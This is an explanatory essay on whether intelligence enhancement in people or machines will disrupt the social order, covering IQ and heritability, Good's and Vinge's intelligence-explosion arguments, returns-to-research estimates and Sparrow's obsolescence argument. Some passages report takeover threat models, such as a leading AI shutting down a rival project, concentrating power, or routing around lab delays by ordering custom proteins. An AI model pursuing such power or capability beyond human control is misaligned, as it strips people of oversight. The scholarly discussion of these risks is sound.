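# The argument that intelligence enhancement, in people or machines, will become possible and upset the social order

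## The claim and the ideas behind it

Some philosophers, computer scientists and forecasters argue that intelligence enhancement will become possible and will upset the social order, meaning the settled arrangements of family, schooling, work, rank and government that people plan their lives around. Intelligence here is the general ability of a person or machine to learn, reason and solve unfamiliar problems. Enhancement means deliberately raising intelligence above what a person or population would otherwise have, or building intelligent machines.

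Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, says human intelligence has been the upper limit on Earth for as long as the species has existed. He expects technology to raise that limit very soon on a historical scale. The candidates are artificial intelligence, drugs, brain implants and genetic techniques.

Whether enhancement is possible and whether it would be disruptive are separate questions. Some people may expect enhancement to work but think societies will adapt to it, while others may think that drugs and genetic methods will never add much to human intelligence but still expect machines to overturn working life.

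### The argument in steps

The philosopher David Chalmers recommends writing speculative arguments out as premises, because opponents can then see exactly what they have to deny and what the denial costs them. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, did this for machine intelligence. The wider argument about enhancement and the social order can take the same form:

1. Intelligence depends on physical features of brains or machines.
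2. People can alter those features on purpose.
3. The gains can exceed ordinary human variation, or arrive faster than people can adjust.
4. The social order works only while neither of those things happens.
5. Therefore enhancement will upset the social order.

Hardly anyone denies that human thinking has some physical basis, since coffee, alcohol and head injuries all change how well people think. The objections come from philosophers and mostly concern machines. Roger Penrose argued that no computer could reproduce human thought, but as Chalmers points out, Penrose allows that the brain is an unusual kind of mechanism, which leaves open the possibility of building another. John Searle argued that a perfect simulation of a brain might still lack a mind, but a machine that can do an accountant's work can displace the accountant whether or not it understands bookkeeping. The machine half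 of the argument would fail under a strong form of dualism, in which something non-physical steers the brain and nobody can reproduce it. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but finds little evidence for that version.

Other critics accept the physical basis but doubt that anyone knows what to alter. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences* (Deary, Cox and Hill, 2021) reviewed about a decade of genetic and brain-imaging research and found modest associations with intelligence but no good account of the mechanisms behind them. In the Petrie-Flom Center's *George Church on Genomics of Cognitive Enhancement* (2024), the geneticist George Church said that studies looking for intelligence genes "tended to come up with very little". Church does not oppose enhancement, and he thinks gene therapy is a more powerful method than drugs.

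Other people expect real gains, but small or slow ones, because humans may already be near a limit or each improvement may make the next one harder. The "or" in the third premise matters here because the effect of a gain depends on its speed as well as its size. Societies already live with wide differences in ability, so a gain of ten IQ points spread over a century might go almost unnoticed. The same gain given to every newborn within five years would leave many children well ahead of their older siblings. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the worry about speed to machines, and warns that many of the resulting problems will not go well unless people prepare in advance.

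The remaining dispute is over how easily the social order would break down. BBVA OpenMind's *Ethics Issues Raised by Human Enhancement* says that enhancement would affect pensions, health insurance, careers and the timing of children, among other things, and warns that social systems may collapse "if they are not rethought". An optimist about institutions can agree and reply that people will rethink them.

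The argument also has a gap, because its premises are about what people can do and its conclusion is about what will happen. Chalmers fills the same gap in his own argument by adding the phrase "absent defeaters", which covers disasters, lack of interest and active prevention. Moral opponents of enhancement, such as the bioethicist Leon Kass, who objects to using medicine to improve healthy people, can accept all the premises and might treat the conclusion as a reason for active prevention.

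### What an IQ score measures

Most evidence about human intelligence uses IQ, a score on reasoning tests scaled so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 15. Test designers try the questions on a large sample of people and convert each person's rank in that sample into points. The scores follow a bell curve, which determines how rare each score is.

| IQ | People above it | Per million people | People above the same mark if everyone gained 15 points |
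|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 15.9% (1 in 6) | 159,000 | 50% (1 in 2) |
| 130 | 2.3% (1 in 44) | 23,000 | 15.9% (1 in 6) |
| 145 | 0.135% (1 in 740) | 1,350 | 2.3% (1 in 44) |

The last column shows why a moderate gain could matter. The typical person would move only from 100 to 115, a level that one person in six already exceeds, but about seventeen times as many people would score above 145 on the original scale.

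The IQ scale is awkward for measuring enhancement. It ranks people against each other, so a person with an IQ of 140 is not twice as intelligent as a person with an IQ of 70. Test designers reset the average to 100 when they draw a new sample, so a gain that everyone shares disappears from the scores. There are also few people to compare with at the top, since a sample of 2,000 would contain about three people above 145. An IQ score would have no clear meaning for a mind far more intelligent than any human.

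Intelligence tests partly measure a general ability. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, however different the tasks. John Carroll later reanalysed more than 400 sets of test data and found a general component, *g*, in every one. It accounted for around 40% of the differences between people. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould dismissed *g* as a by-product of the statistical method. Deary and colleagues say he was wrong, but that nobody knows what causes *g*. The rest of the variation comes from narrower abilities, such as memory or verbal skill, from factors specific to each test, and from chance. A drug that improved only memory might therefore raise a test score without improving general ability.

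Intelligence test scores at age 11 correlate at up to 0.8 with national examination results at 16 (a correlation of 1 would be a perfect match), and moderately with performance at work. People who score 15 points higher in youth have a 20 to 25% lower risk of illness and death over the following decades. Those are strong results for a short test, but the scores leave out many of the differences between people, including differences in many mental abilities. Chalmers also warns that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. The argument about the social order can still hold if a machine's abilities are uneven, provided that they include the ones employers pay for.

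### Heritability and the limits of change

Heritability is the share of the differences between people in a population that goes with genetic differences between them. It is written *H*² = Var(*G*)/Var(*P*), where Var(*P*) is the total variance of the trait (the square of the standard deviation) and Var(*G*) is the variance of its genetic component. Twin and family studies estimate the heritability of intelligence at about 50% across all ages. Some estimates for children are as low as 20 to 30%, and those for adults reach 70% or slightly more. Studies that compare the DNA of unrelated people usually give lower estimates of 20 to 30%, probably because they miss much of the effect of rarer variants.

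People often read high heritability as a limit on change. The psychologist Arthur Jensen did so in a notorious article, when he argued from the heritability of IQ that social programmes could not reduce the gap in scores between White and non-White Americans. This is a mistake, because a change in environment can raise everyone's score without altering heritability. Suppose a population has an average IQ of 100, a variance of 225 (15 squared) and a heritability of 50%, so that genes and environment each account for 112.5 of the variance. If better schooling adds ten points to everyone's score on the original scale, the average rises to 110, but both variances are unchanged and heritability is still 50%.

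Height is a real example of a highly heritable trait whose average has changed. *Open problems in human trait genetics* cites a study of British data that put the heritability of height at around 70%, yet average height has risen for more than a century. Measured intelligence has risen too. *Secular trends in physical growth, biological maturation, and intelligence* lists nutrition, sanitation, health care and schooling among the usual explanations, but expresses doubt that any single cause accounts for the whole rise.

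Low heritability is just as easy to misread. Genes direct the growth of the human hand, but much of the variation in how many fingers people have comes from accidents with machinery, according to *Genes, Heritability, 'Race', and Intelligence*. High heritability need not reflect genes alone. In *Genes, culture, and scientific racism*, Lala and Feldman (2024) describe early models in which a trait that parents passed to their children by culture still looked highly heritable.

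Heritability can help estimate how much embryo selection could achieve. Breeders use a narrower version of it, which counts only genetic effects that add together, to estimate how strongly a herd or crop will respond to selection. In humans, it gives a rough idea of how much existing genetic variation is available to people choosing among embryos with a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of many genetic variants. The estimate can mislead because part of it may come from parents' genes acting through the home they provide, and that part would be the same whichever embryo they chose. Heritability gives no information about drugs, implants or genetic changes that no one yet carries.

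### The pattern of a human life

Until now, every human mind has come from birth and about two decades of growth and schooling. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to get more intelligent results, and reproduction is not obviously extendible. The main stages of a modern life all rely in some way on minds being produced this way.

Parents are typically 25 to 30 years older than their children, and can guide them because the children start with much the same natural abilities as their parents did and will need many of the same lessons. Schools group children by year of birth, which works if children of the same age learn at broadly similar speeds and if this year's six-year-olds are enough like last year's to be taught the same lessons.

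Employers may have to rely on a degree or professional licence earned at 22 for forty years. They can trust it if people keep roughly the same rank in ability as they age and if newcomers do not start far ahead of existing workers. There is good evidence for the first condition, since intelligence scores at 11 correlate at between 0.6 and 0.7 with scores at about 80. Seniority, under which pay and authority rise with years of service, requires that experience make up for slower thinking. This fits psychologists' findings that vocabulary and general knowledge hold fairly steady into old age, while speed, memory and abstract reasoning decline from young or middle adulthood.

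Retirement at around 65 depends on people declining at a predictable age. Bostrom and Roache argue in *Ethical Issues in Human Enhancement* (2008) that slower ageing would let people contribute to society well beyond 65. A treatment that preserved reasoning into people's eighties would unsettle pension rules for the same reason.

Some of these assumptions are more fragile than others. Teachers already cope with a wide range of ability in one classroom, and families lasted through a century of rising test scores. Credentials and seniority seem more vulnerable because both depend on older workers holding their position relative to younger ones. Credentials and seniority would be the first to suffer from obsolescence, which occurs when a person's abilities fall behind those of people enhanced later with better techniques.

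### Therapy, enhancement and getting ahead

Medical ethics usually separates therapy, which restores or sustains health, from enhancement, which goes beyond it. Growth hormone is therapy for a child who lacks it and enhancement for a child with normal levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Human Enhancement* (2015, revised 2025) concludes from such cases that the term "enhancement" applies to uses of a technology rather than to the technology itself.

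Therapy is hard to distinguish from enhancement when the trait is intelligence. Bostrom and Roache give a pair of cases that can be restated in IQ points. A brain disease lowers a woman's IQ from 130 to 115, and a cure restores it to 130. A man with no disease has an IQ of 70, and a treatment raises it to 85. Her treatment counts as therapy and his as enhancement, though she ends up 45 points above him. The label is a poor guide to a treatment's social effect, but it may well affect how the treatment becomes available. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, regulators are likely to approve general cognitive enhancers only for patients with neurological diseases, after which healthy people, especially those feeling the effects of age, would seek them out.

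Economists and philosophers also distinguish positional goods, whose value depends on having more of them than others have, from absolute goods, which are worth having even when everyone has them. Height is largely positional. A tall man may gain some social advantage, but if everyone grew three inches, nobody would be better off. Knowing how to avoid an illness is an absolute good, because it is just as useful when everyone else knows it too. Intelligence has both kinds of benefit. It helps a person win a university place that someone else then loses, and it helps people make discoveries that everyone can use. Enhancement is therefore hard to refuse, because individuals would fear falling behind and governments could justify allowing it by pointing to the shared benefits.

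### Three routes at different speeds

Enhancing living adults may be the quickest way to alter the human workforce. Possible methods include drugs, brain stimulation, gene therapy and brain-computer interfaces, which carry signals between the brain and a computer. An adult who took an effective pill would already have a job and a rank, so colleagues might notice the difference within weeks. Chalmers suspects that this approach can raise intelligence only so far, because living tissue is slow and the brain's layout may also impose limits.

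Changing people before birth, by selecting embryos or editing their DNA, is much slower. If every child conceived from tomorrow were enhanced, the first would start work in about twenty years, and the last unenhanced workers would retire in about 65. Iterated embryo selection, a proposed laboratory technique, could shorten part of the process by running several rounds of breeding on cells before any child was born. The Uncertain Future's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for an online forecasting model, notes that this avoids the usual wait of 16 to 18 years for each generation to mature, but the resulting child would still have to grow up.

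Machines, unlike people, don't need years to grow up. Training the first capable system may take years of research, but The Uncertain Future points out that its owners can then copy it with everything it has learned. The supply of computers limits how many copies can work at once. A profession that now needs two decades to raise each new member could face many fully trained competitors in the same year. If the copies could also design better machines, those machines might design still better ones, in what the statistician I. J. Good called an "intelligence explosion".

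## The case that smarter minds would build still smarter ones

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called it "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he also wrote that human survival depended on building one early.

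Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and nobody did. A more serious problem is that he showed only that such a machine could make one improvement, not that the next would be as large or that machines would keep finding more. Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a designer's intelligence leads to a matching increase in the intelligence of what it can design.

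Good also required more of the machine than his argument needed. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, points out that natural selection produced human beings even though it could not write a paper on computer science. He thinks a machine could start the process if it were very good at designing AI, even if it were still bad at other things, such as charming people.

### Vinge's four routes

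Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, widened the argument to include people. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) gave four ways that greater-than-human intelligence might arrive. A computer might become superhumanly intelligent, or a large network of computers and their users might together. People might work so closely with computers that the combination counted as superhuman. Biologists might also improve the human brain directly. Vinge called the arrival of such intelligence the Singularity, a point beyond which the old ways of predicting human affairs would stop working.

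Three of the routes depend on better computer hardware. Hardware had improved at a steady rate for decades, and Vinge based his forecast on that trend. For about thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. As of December 2026, about four years of that period remain.

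Vinge thought that intelligence amplification, or using computers and other tools to make people more capable, was probably much easier than building an independent machine mind. He argued that evolution had already solved the hardest design problems in people, so engineers could add to a working mind without first understanding how it worked. He thought a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test. Machines have since advanced further than this reasoning would suggest, perhaps because engineers learned to train capable systems without first understanding human thought. But Vinge feared that amplification, too, would be dangerous, creating "a rather sinister elite" of enhanced individuals who still had the competitive instincts of their ancestors.

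He saw no way to stop any of this by law, because each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government banning it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

Vinge also described a failure in which hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the design work needed for further progress. Rapid growth in the speed of individual processors did end, in 2004 according to Yudkowsky. But manufacturers kept fitting more transistors on each chip, and engineers were by then using computers to help design chips with billions of them, so the failure Vinge described did not really happen.

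### Three claims under one name

The Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) applied the same reasoning to brain enhancement, links between brains and computers, and AI. In an early statement, reproduced in the blog post *[Prospective] The Singularity Institute*, it said that the Singularity "snowballs once it occurs", because technology is a product of intelligence. Its sole aim at the time was to bring the Singularity about.

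By 2007, people were using the word "singularity" for several different ideas. In a post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that year, Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change (Ray Kurzweil) | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date the arrival of AI fairly precisely |
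| Event Horizon (Vinge) | Minds smarter than ours will make the future stranger than new gadgets would | Nobody can predict anything about the world after such minds exist |
| Intelligence Explosion (Good, Yudkowsky) | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to become smarter still | Each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar size, up to physical limits |

Although the core claims support each other, the strong claims conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends today's trend in computing power to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable and that progress will not speed up when smarter minds take over the research.

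The differences affect how well society could prepare. Smooth acceleration would at least give educators and employers a timetable. If the Event Horizon school is right, they could not know what to prepare for, and in an intelligence explosion they might know and still not have time. Evidence for one school may do little to support another. Decades of steady growth in computing power support Kurzweil's curves, for example, but do not show that a smarter mind could improve itself.

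### How the feedback adds up

The strong claim of the Intelligence Explosion school can be written as a sum. Suppose one gain in intelligence lets the improved minds make *k* further gains of the same size, and each of those leads to *k* more. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total approaches 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, though physics would presumably impose one.

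| *k* | Total after 10 cycles | Total after 50 cycles | Eventual total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 11 | 51 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | 1,281 | No limit |

A process with *k* at 0.9 would look impressive for a while and then fade. Someone watching the first few cycles might struggle to tell it from one with *k* at 1.1. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses more general equations in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* to reach a similar conclusion, that nobody can tell from the returns over a limited period whether a process will eventually explode.

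Yudkowsky borrows *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces. In the first human-made self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, *k* was 1.0006 and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without the delay, the same *k* would have doubled the level every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback process therefore depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on *k*.

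If each cycle of intelligence enhancement takes 25 years, ten cycles take 250 years. If each takes six months, ten take five years. A shorter cycle can easily make up for a smaller gain per cycle. Yudkowsky compares an investment that grows 100-fold in a year with one that grows by 0.1 percent every hour. If the owner reinvests the proceeds, the second grows more than 6,000-fold in a year.

This is the main reason why a biological version of the explosion would be slow. Pearce (2012), in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, expects enhanced people to design children who are more enhanced still. Those children have to grow up before they can do research, and Pearce thinks the gains would build up over hundreds and perhaps thousands of years. The biological route would be slower than the machine route even with a much higher *k*. If every gain in people led to two more, the total would reach 7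 after two 25-year cycles, which is fifty years. Machines with a *k* of only 1.1 and a six-month cycle would pass 7 in two and a half years.

Pearce also proposes a faster route, in which adults edit their own genes later this century with the help of software. The cycle of improvement would no longer have to wait for children to grow up, but the edits would still need testing, and he admits that proper long-term trials in people would take decades. He expects enthusiasts to skip them. His own example shows the danger, since mice with extra copies of one gene learned better but also seemed to feel more pain. People who skipped the trials would shorten the cycle, but they might not learn the full effects of their edits until later.

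### Why institutions might not keep up

Societies have usually had decades to absorb large changes. People who expect an intelligence explosion think it would leave too little time to adapt. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that the pace of AI progress could rise tenfold within about a year and a half of AI taking over all AI research, if nothing else slowed it down. At that pace, a student would see forty years' worth of AI progress, measured at today's rate, during a four-year degree.

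Governments could have the same trouble as universities. Yudkowsky assumes that a powerful bureaucracy needs weeks or months to react. New laws and safeguards can take years, and Chan and colleagues argue that they would come too late if officials waited for the explosion to begin. AI also might not speed up defences as much as threats. It might help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while health workers must vaccinate people one at a time.

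Chan and colleagues also worry that an intelligence explosion could concentrate power by letting one government or company vastly out-think the rest. Courts, legislatures and rival states can restrain one another only while none of them has that advantage. Yudkowsky describes an extreme case in which a project leads its nearest rival by seven days. If the leading machine improves fast enough in that time, it may be able to shut the rival down.

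A milder version is possible. Yudkowsky associates it with the economist Robin Hanson, who expects AI to speed up the whole world economy rather than one project, until output doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. Yudkowsky says this slower change would give people some chance to react. Chan and colleagues add that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as mathematics, well before it is superhuman in general, which would also give societies more time. Even so, an economy that doubled every year would grow about fifteen times as fast as today's, so the milder version could still upset careers and pensions.

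### Diminishing returns

Researchers usually make the easy discoveries first. Chan and colleagues cite work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, who found that fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed more and more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. Smarter machines might likewise find each new problem harder than the last, and *k* could fall below 1.

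In the most pessimistic case, performance grows only with the logarithm of effort. With base-10 logarithms, 1,000 units of work would produce a gain of 3. Reinvesting that gain would bring the work to 1,003 units and the gain to only 3.001, so the explosion would stall almost immediately. Yudkowsky calls this an "intelligence fizzle".

Chess programs seem to support the bleak case, because each fixed increase in their Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, requires multiplying the computing power. Yudkowsky replies that better software removed much of the need for extra computing power. The program Deep Rybka 3 was rated about 500 points above Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov, and ran on about a fifth of the computing power. Ord makes the more basic objection that Elo is a logarithmic scale, so the same steady progress looks exponential when measured by the odds of beating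 a fixed opponent. This is a problem for both sides, because the sum above assumes gains "of the same size" and there is no agreed unit for intelligence.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that self-improvement would not fizzle out comes from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and human brains are only about four times the size of chimpanzee brains. Critics can answer that much of the human advantage came from language, a gain that happens only once. Yudkowsky doubts that a species as young as ours has already made every gain of that kind. He may be right, but nobody knows how many are left, and he admits that the evolutionary record is hard to put into numbers.

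Yudkowsky's better reply to the economists is that their record of diminishing returns comes from researchers whose brains never improved. For decades, human engineers doubled computing speed about every 18 months. If the engineers themselves ran on those computers, the next doubling might take nine months and the one after that four and a half. He does not trust the exact figures, but he argues that faster engineers should solve the same problems sooner, however hard they are.

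He also thinks that science gains less than it should from adding people, which would make its past record a poor guide to what machines could do. In 1999 Kasparov played an internet chess match against a team of more than 50,000 people and won. Human players cannot copy a skill from one head to another, which machines could do. However, Kasparov was apparently reading his opponents' online discussions, which makes the match weaker evidence.

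Economists now try to measure the balance directly. They write *r*, which is different from *k*, for the returns to research effort. Assuming that AI does all the research, *r* measures how fast research labour grows relative to how fast problems get harder. When *r* is 1, the quality of AI software grows at a constant percentage rate. That rate rises over time if *r* is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Chan and colleagues report central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research.

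They derive their tenfold speed-up from these estimates by assuming that the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months. With average values from the three areas, each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

The central estimates favour an explosion, but not by much. In two of the three areas, the 90% range extends below 1. The estimates also come from years when companies were buying far more computing power, so some of the progress credited to better software may have come from bigger computers. The estimates could also be too low, because most leave out improvements developers make after a model's initial training.

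### Experiments and factories

Thinking faster does not help much when equipment limits the work. Yudkowsky's example is astronomy, where doubling the speed of every astronomer's thoughts might only make them more frustrated by the wait for telescope time. He considers astronomy unusual because most laboratories close at night so that their staff can sleep. This suggests that people, rather than instruments, are holding up the work. New instruments still take time to build, and he compares that time to the delayed neutrons that slowed the Chicago reactor.

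Yudkowsky argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would find a way round the delay. It might work out how proteins fold, order custom proteins from commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and use them to build tiny factories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold made accurate predictions of protein structure routine after 2020, but nobody has yet built the tiny factories. This does not refute Yudkowsky, who was imagining a far more capable designer, but it suggests that solving the thinking problem may leave most of the practical work undone.

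AI research may run short of computing power, which developers need to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the outcome depends heavily on how easily extra thought can replace extra computing. If it is a poor replacement, useful research effort is limited however many artificial researchers a company runs. Better software alone could then cause an explosion only if discoveries made further discoveries so much easier that human researchers could have set one off by themselves. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on this question mixed, mainly because nobody knows whether experiments must grow along with the largest AI systems.

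In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, the economist Karthik Tadepalli (2026) argues that AI has to become able to do more kinds of research task while also using less computing for each one. If it only becomes more efficient, huge numbers of artificial researchers will wait for people to finish the tasks that machines cannot do. A fixed stock of computers will have to cover more and more tasks if AI only becomes more capable. Vinge had made a related point about quantity and quality when he asked whether a dog's mind, running very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

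Tadepalli ran simulations based on recent AI progress, and 49% of them produced an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the runs. The simulations leave out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so 49% is probably too high as an overall forecast.

Equipment also limits how short a cycle can become. Ord notes that an AI system might redesign the software around itself in seconds, but training a better model takes months, and replacing the machines that print computer chips could take decades. The quickest cycles change only a small part of what makes AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out early. Ord proves that growth cannot become infinite on a particular date, as it does in some simpler models, unless cycles can shrink towards zero. He thinks it more plausible that growth would accelerate while AI takes over the research,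 continue for a time at a fast but steady percentage rate, and then level off.

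## The case that each generation would be outdated by the next

In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) describes a problem that would arise from steady progress alone, whereas an intelligence explosion would need every gain to produce at least one more of the same size. He considers how people buy a phone or a camera and find a better one in the shop a few months later, and asks what would happen if their own brains went out of date in the same way.

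### Sparrow's argument

Nobody can yet raise human intelligence by much, so Sparrow reasons that anyone who thinks enhancement is worth debating now must expect the techniques to improve quickly. Parents would have to choose many of the most powerful ones before a child's birth or in its first years, and the child could not get a newer version later. Children born a few years afterwards would get something better. Each group of people born or enhanced around the same time would therefore soon fall behind the next. Sparrow calls this an "enhanced rat race".

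Sparrow (2019), in *Yesterday's child*, applies the argument to gene editing. Children conceived in 2035 would have significantly better enhancements than those conceived in 2030, and children conceived in 2040 would have better ones still. If the technology improved fast enough, a child's genes would be out of date at birth, because clinics would already be giving newer edits to new embryos.

The argument rests on a rather quick inference that the progress that makes enhancement possible will continue afterwards. Airliners got much faster until the early jet age and have flown at about the same speed since. If enhancement followed that pattern, a few early cohorts would fall behind and everyone born later would be on equal terms. Sparrow accepts that his worry applies only if improvement is rapid and continuing. He calls this the most plausible way for enhancement to arrive, if it arrives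 at all, but in the 2019 paper he says he is sceptical of claims that technology is improving exponentially.

He has in mind the pace of consumer electronics, where a five-year-old product looks clunky and a ten-year-old one may not work. He thinks the argument fails if enhancement improves over decades, more like psychiatry. People would then keep their advantage for thirty or forty years before younger people overtook them, which is close to what happens already.

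He also sets aside the Singularity. He points out that cancer survival and fusion power have not improved exponentially, and he sees little reason to treat computer hardware as the model for all technology. If one did happen, his argument would no longer apply, because goods might become so plentiful that people stopped competing for them.

### Why people could not simply upgrade

Updating would solve the problem for some enhancements. For example, someone who takes a pill to need less sleep can switch to a better pill. Sparrow thinks writers on enhancement have unconsciously assumed that all other enhancements will work the same way.

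Adults could not upgrade to newer versions of embryo selection or germline editing, since each person is an embryo only once. Brain implants might be hard to upgrade too. Surgeons give cochlear implants to deaf children as early as they can, because a young brain learns more easily to interpret the signals. If other implants also need a young brain, an adult could not start again with a new model. Surgery can leave scars or remove tissue that a later device would need. Even switching drugs could be difficult if patients became dependent on an old one and could not safely combine it with its replacement.

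Cost would stop other people from upgrading. In electronics, the price of any particular feature falls while the price of the newest product stays roughly constant. If enhancements were priced the same way, someone who spent all their savings on one might never again be able to afford the best available. Sparrow argues that publicly funding one enhancement for every citizen would not be enough, because that enhancement would go out of date too. The state would have to re-enhance the whole population every few years. If the enhancements were made to embryos, even an unlimited budget would not help people already born.

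Some supporters of enhancement hope to avoid upheaval by proceeding in moderate steps. *Weak transhumanism* (2023) concedes that the steps would accumulate, so a new generation would receive all the earlier improvements plus one more. It suggests giving some of these improvements before birth or in early childhood, so that nobody experiences a sudden large change. This may protect people's sense of identity, but it would not close the gap with older people who missed those steps.

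### The costs of falling behind

Sparrow divides the costs of obsolescence into objective ones, which affect people's social and economic position whatever they feel about it, and subjective ones.

The main objective harm is a shorter prime of life. Sparrow estimates that people now spend perhaps 20 to 30 years at the peak of their powers relative to others. In an enhanced rat race, that might shrink to two or three years in their early twenties, when they would have to work furiously to prepare for the decline. After that they would still be ahead of older people, but employers and voters would increasingly look to the young for positions of responsibility. The year in which people were enhanced would become a social division alongside class, sex and race.

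An obsolete enhancement could be worse than none. Sparrow imagines a person who never learns to read because a brain implant gives them direct access to the internet. When the manufacturer goes out of business and nobody sells the batteries, the person loses that access and still cannot read.

Being outdated would make people unhappy. They would regret not having waited a few years for something better, and they would keep meeting younger people who had it. Being ahead of their elders might not make up for this, because research cited by Sparrow suggests that people mind being below others more than they enjoy being above them. A culture that promoted enhancement would also make it harder to be content with fixed abilities, and people who lived longer would spend more years behind.

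The philosopher Julian Savulescu, in *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, thinks much of this regret would rest on a mistake. Suppose parents have a son, Jonny, and edit his genes so that he will live to 160. If they had waited ten years, they could have had a child who would live to 320, but that child would have come from a different egg and sperm and been a different person. Waiting would not have given Jonny a longer life, so his parents have not harmed him. The exception is an embryo that parents could have kept frozen until the technique improved, and Savulescu suggests a law against long storage.

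This is a good answer to Jonny's complaint against his parents, but it does not help him when he and Wilma apply for the same job. Savulescu's example also favours his side. Extra years of life are worth having even if other people get more of them, and Savulescu says he would be furious if a government had denied him 80 extra years to spare him from envy. Intelligence is a more mixed case because its value depends partly on how much of it other people have.

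Sparrow thinks the problem can arise even if people are not competitive. A couple might want a cleverer child purely because understanding things is good in itself. Their child would still fall behind later cohorts and be at a disadvantage in the job market. Refusing enhancement would leave the child even further behind, so each family has a reason to go ahead even if all of them would prefer that nobody could enhance their children. Economists call this a collective action problem, and Sparrow's solution is for governments to consider banning enhancements that people cannot update.

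Sparrow admits that those left behind might gain from living among cleverer people, who could produce more wealth and share it through taxes. An obsolete person might well be richer than an unenhanced person is today. But he doubts that this would make up for the loss of status, and he doubts that the later-born would be generous, since rich Californians do little about life expectancy in poor countries. He also notes that economists disagree about how much happier rising incomes make people, which leaves the overall balance uncertain.

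### Two rates of progress

Sparrow does not quantify the gap between cohorts, but a simple model can illustrate it. Suppose that the largest IQ gain available at birth rises by *g* points a year on the original scale, and that all parents choose it. People born *t* years apart then differ by an average of *g* × *t* points, so a 25-year-old trails that year's newborns by 25*g* points, though the full difference would not show until the newborns grew up. The gap is 7.5 points if *g* is 0.3, roughly the pace at which test scores rose in many countries during the twentieth century, and 50 points if *g* is 2.

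Individuals vary a great deal around these averages. If the standard deviation within each cohort stays at 15, the difference between two people picked at random has a standard deviation of 15 × √2, or about 21 points. The table shows how often the later-born person would score higher, given that spread.

| Years between births | Gap if *g* = 0.3 | Later-born person ahead | Gap if *g* = 2 | Later-born person ahead |
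|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 51% | 2 | 54% |
| 3 | 0.9 | 52% | 6 | 61% |
| 10 | 3 | 56% | 20 | 83% |
| 25 | 7.5 | 64% | 50 | 99% |
| 30 | 9 | 66% | 60 | 99.8% |

The average gap between siblings born three years apart would be less than one point in the slow case, and no parent would notice it. In the fast case it would be six points, which ordinary differences between siblings would still hide in many families. If they were born ten years apart, the younger child would be 20 points ahead on average, which would be much harder to miss, and might be helping the older one with homework well before finishing school.

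Pupils in the same class would differ because of their dates of birth by at most 0.3 points on average in the slow case and 2 in the fast case. The youngest would have the newest enhancements, which might make up for some of the disadvantage of being the youngest. The lessons would be a bigger problem. After ten years, a teacher's pupils would be only three points ahead of the first class in the slow case, but in the fast case the typical pupil would be at 120 on the original scale, a level that only about one in eleven of the first class exceeded. Schools would then have to rewrite the syllabus every few years, and teachers trained on the old one would be teaching children who learned faster than the teachers ever had.

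If an examination board set its top grade at a standard that one pupil in six could reach, equivalent to an IQ of 115, about 21% of pupils would reach it ten years later in the slow case and 63% in the fast case. The board could raise the standard every year, but employers would then need to know the year of a certificate to interpret the grade. Students who took a year off before university would also be at a disadvantage. In the fast case, they would compete with a cohort in which 36% more people scored above 130 than in their own.

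A 32-year-old job applicant would trail a 22-year-old by three points in the slow case and 20 in the fast case. Ten years of experience should easily outweigh the three-point gap. Sparrow expects employers to want young people for "a few short years" and then lose interest as the next cohort arrives. That is plausible for jobs in which people mainly solve new problems, but less so for surgeons or electricians, because test scores are only moderately related to job performance and practice matters a lot.

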